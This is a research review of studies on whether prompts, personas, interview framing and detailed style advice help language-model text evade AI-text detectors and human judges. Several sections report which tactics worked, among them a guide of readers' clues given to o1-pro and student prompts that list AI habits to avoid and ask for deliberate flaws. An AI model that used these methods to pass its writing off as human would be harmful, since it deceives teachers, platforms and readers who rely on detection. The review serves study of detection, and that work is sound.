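| Version | Average length in tokens | Verb variety | Mean detector score | Share that escaped |
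|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a child | 112 | 0.764 | 0.989 | 1.2% |
| Neutral | 197 | 0.818 | 1.000 | 0% |
| PhD level | 184 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0% |

This is better evidence that a prompt can change lexical variety than the rewriting test is, because text length doesn't explain the differences. The PhD texts had much higher verb variety than the neutral ones, though they were about as long. The child texts were the shortest, which should have raised their verb variety, but it was the lowest of the three.

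Detection hardly changed. The neutral texts already had the maximum score, so this test could not show whether extra variety makes a text easier to detect. Creanga and Dinu stress that even the child texts were more varied than the human average of 0.57. That comparison is unfair, because the human texts contained 62 verbs on average and a text of 112 tokens can hardly have that many.

One of the child texts, about the food chain, evaded the classifier completely, with a score of 0.000. It used a single sentence pattern throughout, and its verb variety was only 0.46. Creanga and Dinu infer that a text had to be plainly repetitive to evade this classifier, but only about one child text in a hundred did so, which is very little evidence to generalise from.

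### Detailed advice and experienced readers

A short request may fail because it doesn't describe what sounding human involves. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave a model much more help.

The study included five experiments, each with 60 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Readers decided whether a person or an AI had written each article, rated their confidence, marked the passages that had influenced them and explained their decision in a paragraph. The readers had no training for the task and never learned which of their answers were right.

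The first experiment used ordinary GPT-4o articles. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the human ones. Russell and colleagues had found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so these five were not a random sample of heavy users. Only these five took part in the later experiments.

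For the last experiment, Russell and colleagues paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, and organised the lists into a guide with explanations and examples. They gave the guide to o1-pro, then a new reasoning model from OpenAI, and told it to write articles that would get past a detector that used the same guide. The previous experiment, which used o1-pro with an ordinary prompt, provides a baseline, although its articles were different. The table shows the share of AI articles that each judge caught. Each percentage is based on 30 articles, so one article changes a judge's result by 3.3 percentage points.

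| Judge | o1-pro, ordinary prompt | o1-pro with detailed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 97% | 100% |
| Average of the five readers | 79% | 74% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 57% | 7% |

The advice made most of the software much worse at detecting AI text. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which both rely on word probabilities, missed most of the AI articles, and GPTZero missed more than half. Pangram missed three of the 30, and a version of it designed for disguised AI text missed one. That version also wrongly flagged 10% of the human articles.

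The readers' majority verdict was right on all 60 articles, including the human ones. Individual readers did less well, and one caught only five of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written with the advice. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and mentioned formality in 83% of explanations in the last experiment. The judges in the Finnish Turing test made a similar mistake. The other four readers caught an average of 95% of the AI articles before the advice and 92.5% with it. The readers also became less sure of themselves, giving 15% of their judgements the lowest confidence rating. Their average rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 7%.

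The advice did make vocabulary a less useful clue. Readers mentioned it in 57% of their correct explanations for the ordinary o1-pro articles and in 42% for the articles written with advice. Other clues remained or changed form. With the advice, the model used a wider range of names, often those of real people connected with the subject, but it gave itself away by adding titles such as "Dr" and "Prof" far more often than human writers do. Readers also noticed odd verb choices, such as saying that wheat "stores" a lineage.

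The test was hard for the readers because the model had their own list of clues. They must have noticed clues they had not listed, or places where the model failed to follow the advice. The result doesn't extend to readers in general, because Russell and colleagues did not show these articles to the less experienced readers. Those readers' accuracy had been close to chance even on GPT-4o's ordinary articles, so it could not have fallen much.

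Newer models are much better than GPT-4o at judging who wrote a text. Some of the same researchers asked models who had written each of about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, December 2026). One of the paper's authors works at Pangram. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

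A teacher with access to a leading chat model can therefore now use it to identify AI text about as well as a commercial detector does. Most of the collections pair human texts with AI ones and do not compare prompts, so they don't show whether a chat model would still miss AI text written with detailed advice.

### Student prompts and three detection tools

Students are more likely to try a few sentences of instruction than a long guide. *You Can't Detect Me! Using Prompt Engineering to Generate Undetectable Student Answers* (Ernst, Rupp and Simbeck, 2025) tested nine such prompts with GPT-4. The model answered, in German, 15 tasks for a master's course in business computing, five from real exams and ten written by ChatGPT. The researchers pasted every answer into the free versions of ZeroGPT, GPTZero and Copyleaks, which gave 45 verdicts for each prompt.

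With a plain prompt, two of the detection tools' 45 verdicts (4%) were "human". Adding a student persona and a request to avoid detection raised this to three (7%). Prompts that asked for a livelier and more elaborate style did little better, at 7% and 20%. The successful prompts named specific AI habits to avoid and also asked for deliberate flaws. With the best of these, 87% of the verdicts were "human".

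In this study, neither a persona with a direct request nor a more elaborate style had much effect, but specific instructions did, as they had with Russell and colleagues' guide. Several prompts also changed the length and structure of the answers, so the experiment can't show which instruction was responsible.

The answers that passed were also much simpler. Ernst and colleagues scored them with a German readability formula on which 4 is very easy and 15 very difficult. Answers to the plain prompt averaged 15.3, and answers to the most successful prompt averaged 8.6, a level suited to readers aged 14 or 15. If a master's student submitted such an answer, it might get past the software, but its simplicity might still surprise the lecturer.

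The study included no answers by real students, so the tools' false-positive rates are unknown, and a tool that labels most simple writing as human would look easy to fool. The researchers also ran each prompt only once per task, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025) reports a similar result with specific instructions. The organisers of this competition for detectors compared human and machine texts by hand, noted the signals that identified the machine texts, and wrote prompts telling models to avoid them. Detectors were noticeably less accurate on the resulting texts than on texts from ordinary prompts.

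No published experiment appears to have compared a direct request with a persona prompt or conversation framing on the same writing tasks and against current detectors. Ernst and colleagues combined the persona with the request, and neither Dhingra and Pruthi nor Opace tested a persona, so it is unclear whether the persona's large advantage in live chat holds for essays and articles.

*Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) compares asking for a human style with giving examples of it, though with only one detector. The paper's detector, EchoPrompt, uses the base and assistant versions of Llama-3-8B. When the prompts pointed out differences between human and AI writing and asked for the human style, EchoPrompt ranked the AI text as more likely to be AI in 99.6% of random pairs of one human and one AI text. When the prompts contained human writing to imitate, the figure was 97.0%. The paper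 attributes the high scores to the fact that a model with assistant training still produced the text in both cases.

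## What personas and interview formats do to the variety of model output

A persona made GPT-4.5 twice as likely to pass as human in live chat, but the researchers did not measure whether the persona also made the model's messages more varied. Other researchers have measured how personas affect variety, usually because they wanted to simulate survey respondents, brainstorm products or produce training data. None of them ran persona texts through a detector, but their experiments can show whether a persona makes output more varied and, where they include human writing, whether the more varied output is closer to it.

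### Names, labels and interviews

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of giving a model the same character, combining three formats with three ways of conveying race and gender. The formats were telling the model that it was the character, asking it to think of such a person, and setting out a short interview in which the character had already answered some questions and the model gave the next answer. The ways of conveying race and gender were a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), a form-like list of categories, and just a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

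Five open assistant models wrote self-descriptions and short social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. To measure output diversity, the researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then averaged the distance between all pairs of texts written for the same group with the same type of prompt. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ,

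diversity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × (sum of the distances between eᵢ and eⱼ over all pairs)

Before measuring diversity, the researchers removed names, pronouns and demographic words that a text had copied from its prompt. They then used a regression to separate the effect of each prompt feature. The table shows the predicted diversity of self-descriptions when the prompt simply tells the model that it is a white man, and the predicted increase from adding a name or an interview.

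| Model | Plain description | Added by a name | Added by an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.243 | 0.068 | 0.009 (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-27b | 0.302 | 0.068 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.358 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.358 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.385 | 0.036 | 0.018 |

Using a name made the output of all five models more varied. The interview format clearly increased variety for three of them, by about 5% to 11%. The other two, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27b, had the least varied output to begin with.

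Names may help because an explicit label makes the text more stereotyped. The models' Black characters often described themselves using words about strength and resilience, and characters from several non-white groups emphasized heritage and culture. Names and interviews each made such words less common. In the most extreme case, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when an English prompt asked it to think of a Hispanic person, and none when the prompt used a surname instead.

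A name seems to leave the model more freedom than a label does, even when the name stays the same. Each group had ten surnames but a label described only one character, so the greater diversity with names could have come from mixing ten characters. To check this, Lutz and colleagues measured diversity separately for each surname and averaged the results, which were very similar to the original ones.

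The experiment shows that some persona prompts produce more varied text than others. It had no condition without a persona, so it can't show that a persona is better than none, and it had no self-descriptions by real people, so it can't show that the extra variety is human-like. The interview format also imitated conversation only very lightly, with a few questions and answers inside a single message.

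The interview format generally made models break character more often, either by refusing the task or by presenting themselves as an AI. Gemma-3-27b did this every time with some combinations of prompt and character. Lutz and colleagues suspect a conflict with the model's standing instructions to act as an AI assistant. They removed these responses before measuring diversity, but anyone who posted one while trying to pass as human would be caught immediately.

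### Brief and detailed personas

Kambhatla and colleagues included answers written without a persona and answers written by people in their test. They used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from PersonaHub, a large public collection of machine-written persona descriptions. They also cut each description down to its opening phrase, so a PR manager with insights into strategy and press releases for influencers became just a "PR manager".

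Each model answered every prompt as every character. The researchers then repeatedly paired the 100 prompts with the 100 characters at random and measured each set of answers, as if a different person had responded to every prompt. This should favour personas, since no character appears twice in a set.

The table gives the results when the prompt also told the model to keep its answer about as long as the human one. For the variety of words and phrases, a higher score means more varied text, but for the other four measures, a lower score does.

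| Measure | People | Llama-3.3-70B: none / brief / detailed persona | DeepSeek-V3: none / brief / detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the text shrinks when compressed as a computer file | 2.51 | 2.57 / 2.51 / 2.51 | 2.29 / 2.24 / 2.20 |
| The same for its sequence of nouns, verbs and other word classes | 4.91 | 5.16 / 5.06 / 5.04 | 4.95 / 4.78 / 4.71 |
| Variety of words and short phrases | 3.03 | 3.08 / 3.09 / 3.08 | 3.32 / 3.37 / 3.38 |
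| Long phrases that recur in different answers | 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Similarity of meaning between answers | 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.55 / 0.55 |

Adding detail to the personas did almost nothing to increase variety. Brief and detailed personas scored within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every measure. The widest gap was in Llama's repeated phrases, where the detailed personas did worse.

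Giving a model any persona made a modest difference to variety. It reduced repetition in both words and grammar, as measured by compression, but it made Llama and two smaller Llama models reuse more long phrases from one answer to the next. Personas did not make either large model's answers less similar in meaning. Without the length limit, personas made Llama's output less varied on three of the five measures.

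In one set of answers, the persona changed the content very little. When asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, Llama recommended Palm Springs, a desert resort hundreds of miles away, with the detailed PR manager persona, with the brief one and with no persona. The answer from the detailed persona mentioned influencers, but all three recommended the same hiking, golf and modernist architecture.

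A detailed writing prompt may limit how much variety a persona adds. Kambhatla and colleagues compared DeepSeek's answers as the detailed and brief versions of a character and found that the two answers tended to be more alike when the writing prompt was longer (a correlation of 0.36). They conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. A student whose assignment specifies the argument, sources and structure might therefore get less variety from a persona than someone who asks for a short story.

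For detection, closeness to the human column matters more than any of these gains. Llama's answers were slightly more repetitive than people's on the two compression measures, and a persona brought them closer to the human figures. DeepSeek's answers were already more varied than people's on three measures, and a persona moved them further from the human figures on all five. Most of these shifts are small, but the same personas made Llama's text more human-like in some respects and DeepSeek's less so, mainly because the two models started on different sides of the human level.

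### More ideas across sessions, fewer within one

A persona can also increase variety between texts while reducing it within each one. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured the two effects separately. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same task in 99 sessions without a persona, 99 with personas of creative fitness entrepreneurs, and 99 with ordinary personas drawn at random from PersonaHub, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

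To compare ideas rather than wording, the researchers had a language model sort every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. The 28 categories could combine in 810 ways. The researchers chose this method over embeddings, which can confuse differences in wording with differences in ideas. Two people's recommendations to eat fruit, worded differently, had a similarity score of only 0.37, while GPT-4o's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope, described in much the same terms, scored 0.71. When they repeated the analysis with embeddings, the order of the conditions stayed the same, but the gap between people and plain GPT-4o looked two to three times as large. Studies that rely only on embeddings may also exaggerate such gaps.

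To measure variety between sessions, Deng and colleagues looked at first ideas, which no earlier idea could have influenced. To measure variety within a session, they counted how many categories it had covered after each idea and fitted a straight line to the counts:

categories covered after n ideas ≈ a + βn

The slope β is roughly the number of new categories that each additional idea adds. It cannot exceed 3, because each idea belongs to only three categories.

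| | People | No persona | Creative personas | Ordinary personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category combinations in all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 164 | 208 |
| Categories in ten first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| New categories per idea (β) | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.985 | 0.875 |

Ordinary personas made the model's whole collection of ideas as varied as the human one. The first ideas show that they did this by starting each session in a different place. Within a session, however, they reduced the number of new categories per idea from 1.023 to 0.875 (p < 0.001). Creative personas had no significant effect within a session (p = 0.25), but they spread the sessions less widely than ordinary personas did.

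Deng and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the persona, which stays in the prompt throughout and so influences the tenth idea as much as the first. A model playing a birdwatcher might begin with an unusual idea, such as a hiking app that follows migration routes, and then keep returning to birds.

Without a persona, GPT-4o explored new categories at almost exactly the human rate. The ordinary personas made each session narrower and so less human-like, but they widened the spread across sessions, which made the set as a whole more human-like. A judge or detector that receives only one list would have evidence of the narrowing but not of the wider spread.

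Newer models seem to vary their starting points less without a persona. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, ten first ideas without a persona covered only 4.2 categories on average, where the lowest possible number is three. Ordinary personas still gave the most varied collection, but by a smaller margin, and with this model creative personas narrowed a session just as much as ordinary ones did.

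Deng and colleagues widened the range of ideas further by telling GPT-4o to list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write out the ideas. With ordinary personas, this raised the slope from 0.875 to 1.067. In equal groups of 83, the model's sessions covered 240 category combinations and the people covered 196. The gain was smaller when the model still had to produce its ideas one at a time. People who followed the same steps did not become more varied. Exceeding human variety is useful to a company that wants new products, but it does not make machine output look human.

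Randomly chosen personas may also do little to make texts more varied. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, asked Gemma 4, an open model from Google, for alternative uses of everyday objects such as a tin can. With random personas, the spread in the answers' meanings rose only from 1.42 to 1.54, and the margins of error overlap. The researchers then had a model rewrite personas over several rounds to make them unlike any already in the collection, and picked a set that differed widely from one another. With these, the spread reached 2.53. A prompt that asked for creativity, with no persona, raised it to about 5.2, though the answers also became less useful.

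Moon and colleagues used a second task, a set of open-ended queries, to see where the added variety lay. They calculated

separation = average distance between different personas' answers − average distance between one persona's own answers

The carefully chosen set of specially written personas scored 0.126 and the random personas 0.068, so the characters in the chosen set were nearly twice as distinct from one another. A third task tested variety within a single answer by asking for ten nouns as unrelated in meaning as possible. Random personas barely changed the average score, which was 89.15 with them and 89.13 without a persona, but the specially written ones scored higher.

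These results support the first step of the three-step claim if "varied" describes a collection of texts. Someone who posts fifty reviews under fifty names could make them less alike by giving the model a very different persona for each one. But the experiments give little reason to expect more variety within any single review.

### Vocabulary in newer models

A detector can measure lexical variety even in a single text. In the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, ChatGPT used a more varied vocabulary than people did, even in passages of equal length. The table gives the other five comparisons, with the range of averages for the eight human groups, which differed in education and in whether English was the writer's dominant language.

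| Measure | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 266–287 | 468 | 543 | 350 | 501 |
| Different words in the essay | 127–138 | 213 | 263 | 207 | 313 |
| Repeats of a word within 20 words (index) | 16.1–16.8 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| How evenly the essay uses its different words | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Overlap in meaning between words | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

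Length explains part of the gap in the second row. The instructions asked for at least 250 words, and the people, who received a flat fee, mostly stopped soon after that. Length does not explain the gap in the third row, which shows how often writers repeated a word soon after first using it. The two older models did so about half as often as people, and the two newer ones about a third as often. This measure also contributed most to the accuracy of the classifier that Kendro and colleagues trained.

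GPT-4.5 and o4-mini were thus further from human writing than their predecessors. All four models are now old, so the trend may not have continued, but it does not support the idea that better models naturally approach human levels of variety.

These essays offer little support for Opace's explanation of low repetition, that models switch to synonyms where people keep the same term. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 did not differ significantly from any group of people in how far the words in an essay share meanings (last row). The models may have avoided repetition by moving on to new points more quickly, but Kendro and colleagues did not test that.

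The eight human groups did not differ significantly in variety. Neither a doctorate nor a first language other than English made a detectable difference in this kind of essay. Telling a model to write as a school leaver or a professor may change its style in many ways, but here the model's output did not already match the variety of human writing at any education level.

### What a role does to vocabulary

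The models in that study had no personas. *Beware of Words* (Martínez, Hernández and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested whether roles change the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Eight roles were adults who differed in age, sex or social class. The other two were a five-year-old child and an erudite person with a rich vocabulary. The researchers also ran both models without a role. GPT-3.5 wrote essays and answered questions from a set of about 500 prompts, and GPT-4 wrote essays on 175 of them.

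Most roles had little effect on lexical variety. Only the child role clearly reduced it, and it did so in Llama 3 but not in Mistral-7B. The reduction fits the low verb variety of the explanations for children in Creanga and Dinu's test. Essays generally had more varied vocabulary than answers to questions, whatever the role.

The erudite role had a stranger effect. Martínez and colleagues measured vocabulary in two ways: they averaged the variety of the individual texts, and they pooled all the texts in a category and measured the pool. One of their pooled measures is

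root type-token ratio = number of different words / √(total number of words)

GPT-3.5's 126 essays on one set of questions contained 4,551 different words out of 52,778 in total. Dividing the number of different words by the square root of the total gives a variety score of 19.8. Giving the model an erudite role noticeably raised the variety across all the texts combined but barely changed the average variety within each text.

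The pooled vocabulary of several texts can become richer even if each text stays as repetitive as before. In an invented example, two texts of 100 words each contain 60 different words, so both have a type-token ratio of 0.60. If they share 40 of those words, the pair contains 80 different words and the pooled measure is 80 / √200, or 5.7. If they share only 20, the pair contains 100 different words and the measure rises to 7.1. The erudite role may have had this effect by using different rare words for different topics.

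The same distinction helps explain what assistant training does. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) had six models continue stories that began with prompts from Reddit. The assistant versions used a more varied vocabulary than their base versions, but their sentence structures and meanings were less varied. This is compatible with the finding of Yang and colleagues that assistant training leaves a model with far fewer plausible words at each step, because a model can write almost the same text every time and still seldom repeat a word within it, as in the three machine-like sentences about the harbour.

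Guo and colleagues also compared the grammar of the models' stories with that of stories by people. More than 99% of the models' sentence structures fell within the range that people used, but the models' range covered only 35% to 75% of people's structures. A reader could therefore read a whole machine-written story without noticing an odd sentence. The missing structures would show only across a large amount of text, such as a classifier's training data.

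Asking these models to be as creative as possible barely changed the vocabulary, grammar or meaning of the stories. But the creativity prompt that Moon and colleagues tested had a large effect on a newer model. The models and tasks differ so much that a result from one is weak evidence of how the same wording would work in another.

### The human level depends on the genre

If people always wrote with more variety than models, any increase in the variety of machine text would make it more human-like. Guo and colleagues tested whether people do write with more variety, using five kinds of text. They took equal-sized samples from the pooled texts for each task, calculated the percentages of single words, word pairs and word triples that were distinct, and averaged the three percentages.

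| Task | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a Wikipedia article | 67.1 | 55.5–63.1 |
| Translating news from French | 61.2 | 57.2–59.4 |
| Summarising a news article | 59.0 | 61.8–65.6 |
| Continuing a story | 59.0 | 52.3–56.9 |
| Writing the next line of a dialogue | 40.3 | 40.7–50.5 |

Human dialogue had by far the lowest lexical variety. All six models wrote with more variety than people in dialogue and news summaries, and with less in the other three tasks, including stories. More variety would therefore have made their stories more human-like but their dialogue less so.

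The dialogue figure may not hold for real chat, because the conversations were scripts for people learning English, with deliberately simple words and everyday topics. Real chat between strangers might be more varied or even more repetitive. The scripts also had the most varied grammar of the five kinds of human text, scoring 72.0 compared with 46.3 to 65.4 for the others, so whether human dialogue is "varied" or "repetitive" depends on the measure.

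A simple condition describes when extra variety helps. Let v be the variety of a model's text, h the human level for that kind of writing and Δ the increase that a prompt produces. The new text is closer to the human level only if

0 < Δ < 2(h − v)

Llama-3.1 scored 52.3 for variety on stories and people scored 59.0, so any increase of less than about 13.5 points would have brought the model closer to the human score. In dialogue, the model scored 46.7 and people scored 40.3, so any increase would widen the gap. A prompt would have to make the model repeat itself more to bring it closer.

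The second step of the three-step claim therefore does not hold in general. The machine text was already more varied than the human text, by at least some measures, in the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, in DeepSeek's answers and in these dialogues. That step has better support for stories by 2024 models.

A model's text could remain easy to identify even if it matched the human level on one measure. Essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 matched the human level for overlap in meaning between words, but they differed from every human group on the other five measures. If a persona prompt corrected one of those differences, a trained classifier could still use the others.

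## Assistant models told to play the human side of a chat

A user simulator is a language model that plays the person in a conversation with a chatbot. Researchers who build these simulators have tested whether a detector can recognise the prompted text, which the experiments on variety did not test.

Developers want simulated users because a fixed list of test questions gives a poor idea of how well a chatbot works. Real users leave out details, correct themselves and add requirements as they go, but recruiting people for every test is slow. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) needed 451 participants to act as customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. Developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users. These simulated users are mostly role-playing language models, according to *Quantifying the Utility of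 User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

An unrealistic simulated user can make a chatbot look better than it is. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, had GPT-4o help simulated users with maths and coding tasks. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when the user was a model trained on real people's messages. Researchers who simulate users therefore have a practical reason to measure how human the simulated messages look.

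Telling an assistant model to play the human side of a chat is a fairly clean test of conversation framing. Everything the model writes is a chat message, the prompt usually doesn't describe a particular character, and large collections of real users' messages are available for comparison. If conversation framing were enough to hide a model's style from a detector, it should do so here. However, the prompts also included instructions to be brief and make typing errors, and neither of the two detector studies compared the same request inside and outside a conversation. The studies can therefore show whether conversation framing is enough, but not how much it contributes.

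### Prompted assistants and a model trained on real users

Naous and colleagues began with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 384,336 conversations. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted without giving the details. The researchers then trained two small Llama base models to write the user's messages, given the summary and the conversation so far, whereas assistant training teaches a model to write the replies. The larger model is called UserLM-8b.

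For comparison, the researchers told four ordinary assistant models to play the user. They gave each model the user's goal and instructed it to write like a real user, with little effort, occasional typing errors, and information spread over several messages, but without exaggerating these habits. They tried several versions of the prompt and kept the one that best helped the models predict what real users had written.

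Pangram then scored 2,000 opening messages from each source for the likelihood that a person had written them. Each message was between 50 and 200 tokens long, or very roughly 40 to 150 words. The researchers also measured output diversity by comparing the words in pairs of opening messages:

difference = 1 − (number of words found in both messages / number of words found in either)

For example, "how do i fix a leaking tap" and "tap leaking what do i do" share four of their eight distinct words, so the difference is 50%.

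| Who wrote the opening messages | Average difference in words | Average Pangram score for "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B assistant, prompted | 81% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B assistant, prompted | 81% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 66% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 74% | 3.3% |
| UserLM-8b | 95% | 80% |
| Real users | 94% | 90% |

Pangram rated the prompted assistants' messages as almost certainly machine-written, although the prompt had asked for the hasty, imperfect writing of real users. Conversation framing, brevity and typing errors were not enough to prevent Pangram from detecting the text.

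The scores are averages rather than miss rates, so GPT-4o's 3.3% could mean that Pangram was completely wrong about a few messages or slightly uncertain about many. The test also excluded very short messages, which give a detector less text to analyze, so the scores may not hold for a chat of five-word remarks.

The table only partly supports the three-step claim. The sources with the most varied messages also look the most human, but the two Llama assistants wrote more varied messages than GPT-4o and still had lower Pangram scores. In a more informative experiment, Naous and colleagues repeated the training starting from assistant models instead of base models. For the smaller simulator, the average difference in words was 89% when it started from an assistant and 91% when it started from a base model, while the Pangram scores were 54% and 79%. Since the two versions had nearly the same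 output diversity, something else must explain most of the 25-point gap in their scores.

### Habits that remain under the role

Naous and colleagues conclude that a prompt barely changes the kind of text an assistant produces. In their view, Pangram detects assistant writing, and a model told to play a user still writes like an assistant. Like Anand and colleagues, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that GPTZero and Pangram often classify base-model text as human, but do so far less often for text from the assistant versions of the same models. Pangram, the company behind the detector, also says that assistant training gives models a tendency to write clearly and helpfully that is very hard to suppress afterwards. The company has an interest in saying so, but the independent results are consistent with its claim.

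These habits are clearest when models playing the user slip back into the assistant's role, as they sometimes do. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A user who wanted help would presumably ask again or give up, but the prompted assistants often answered the question themselves. GPT-4o did so in 61% of cases and the other three in 20% to 37%, while the simulators trained on real messages did so in at most 9%.

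Some of these lapses may not be mistakes, since a real person who knew the answer might also give it, and the researchers had no human results to compare with on this test. Prompted assistants also copied more words from the description of their goal than real users did, and they rarely ended a conversation when the real user had ended it.

Staying in role is also different from sounding human. GPT-4o slipped out of its role most often but had the highest Pangram score of the four prompted assistants. The version of the larger simulator trained from an assistant model stayed in role 95% of the time but scored only 57% with Pangram.

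How researchers prompt these models may contribute to the problem. For every message, they give the model a new instruction that contains the conversation so far and ask it what the user would write next. The model therefore writes the user's message as an answer to a request, which is what it was trained to write. A simulator such as UserLM-8b is instead trained to write in the user's place.

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with people who played the same customers. About 29% of the people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite expressions such as "please" and "thanks" in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15%. In one task, the chatbot asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only these details, while GPT-4o wrote a cheerful full sentence and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number.

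The researchers then tried to correct such differences with a more detailed prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They call this a persona prompt, although it lists behaviours rather than describing a person. The table shows the share of messages with each feature in the same 50 tasks.

| Feature | People | GPT-5-mini, standard prompt | GPT-5-mini, detailed prompt |
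|---|---|---|---|
| Polite expressions | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Signs of emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Long dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The detailed prompt made the model less polite, as intended, but the model also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. It showed fewer signs of emotion, although the prompt had asked for frustration. It also used even more long dashes, which the prompt had not targeted. Its score on a 0-to-100 index that combines several kinds of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

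This was a small test of one model, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it does not prove that prompting must fail. But it shows how a prompt can correct one habit while leaving others unchanged or making them worse, and a trained classifier could still use those remaining habits.

The same study suggests that Pangram's score is an incomplete measure of human behaviour. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index, lower than most of the prompted assistants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow instructions for a complicated role. Its messages may look human individually even though it is poor at acting like a particular customer with a particular problem.

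### Current models and more complicated tasks

The assistants that Naous and colleagues tested are now old, and newer models might be better at following an instruction to write like a user. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using much the same prompt and six newer assistants, including GPT-5.6-Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The simulators made four attempts at each of 2,000 tasks taken from real WildChat conversations.

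Three trained classifiers predicted whether the user's side of each conversation was real. The researchers trained the first separately for each simulator, so it could learn that simulator's peculiarities, and the second on conversations from all the simulators together. The third, Pangram 4, received up to about the first 100 words of the user's messages.

Each classifier gave a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means human. If s is the score from the simulator's own classifier, g the score from the general one and p the score from Pangram, a conversation passed when

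max(s, g, p) ≥ 0.5

A simulator therefore had to fool only one of the three classifiers. A conversation with scores of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.65 would pass even though two of the scores strongly indicated machine-written text. The table gives average scores as percentages, followed by the share of conversations that passed.

| Who played the user | Simulator's own classifier | General classifier | Pangram 4 | Passed |
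|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 10.2% |
| UserLM-8b | 12.7 | 23.9 | 40.2 | 50.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% |

If a platform flagged a conversation only when all three classifiers agreed, it would miss 71.8% of conversations from UserLM-2.0, the new simulator that Gul and colleagues trained. It would miss only 10.2% from GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the prompted assistants, even though requiring agreement makes simulators easier to miss. The rule would wrongly flag none of the real users in this test.

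Despite the 71.8% result, a detector's owner who had examples of UserLM-2.0's writing could still recognise most of it. A classifier trained on the model's own conversations gave it an average score of only 9.4. The same kind of classifier gave GPT-5.6-Sol an average of 0.3.

UserLM-8b's Pangram score was 80 in the earlier study and 40 in this one. Gul and colleagues used a newer version of Pangram, scored several messages together instead of only the first, and used different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from improvements in the detector.

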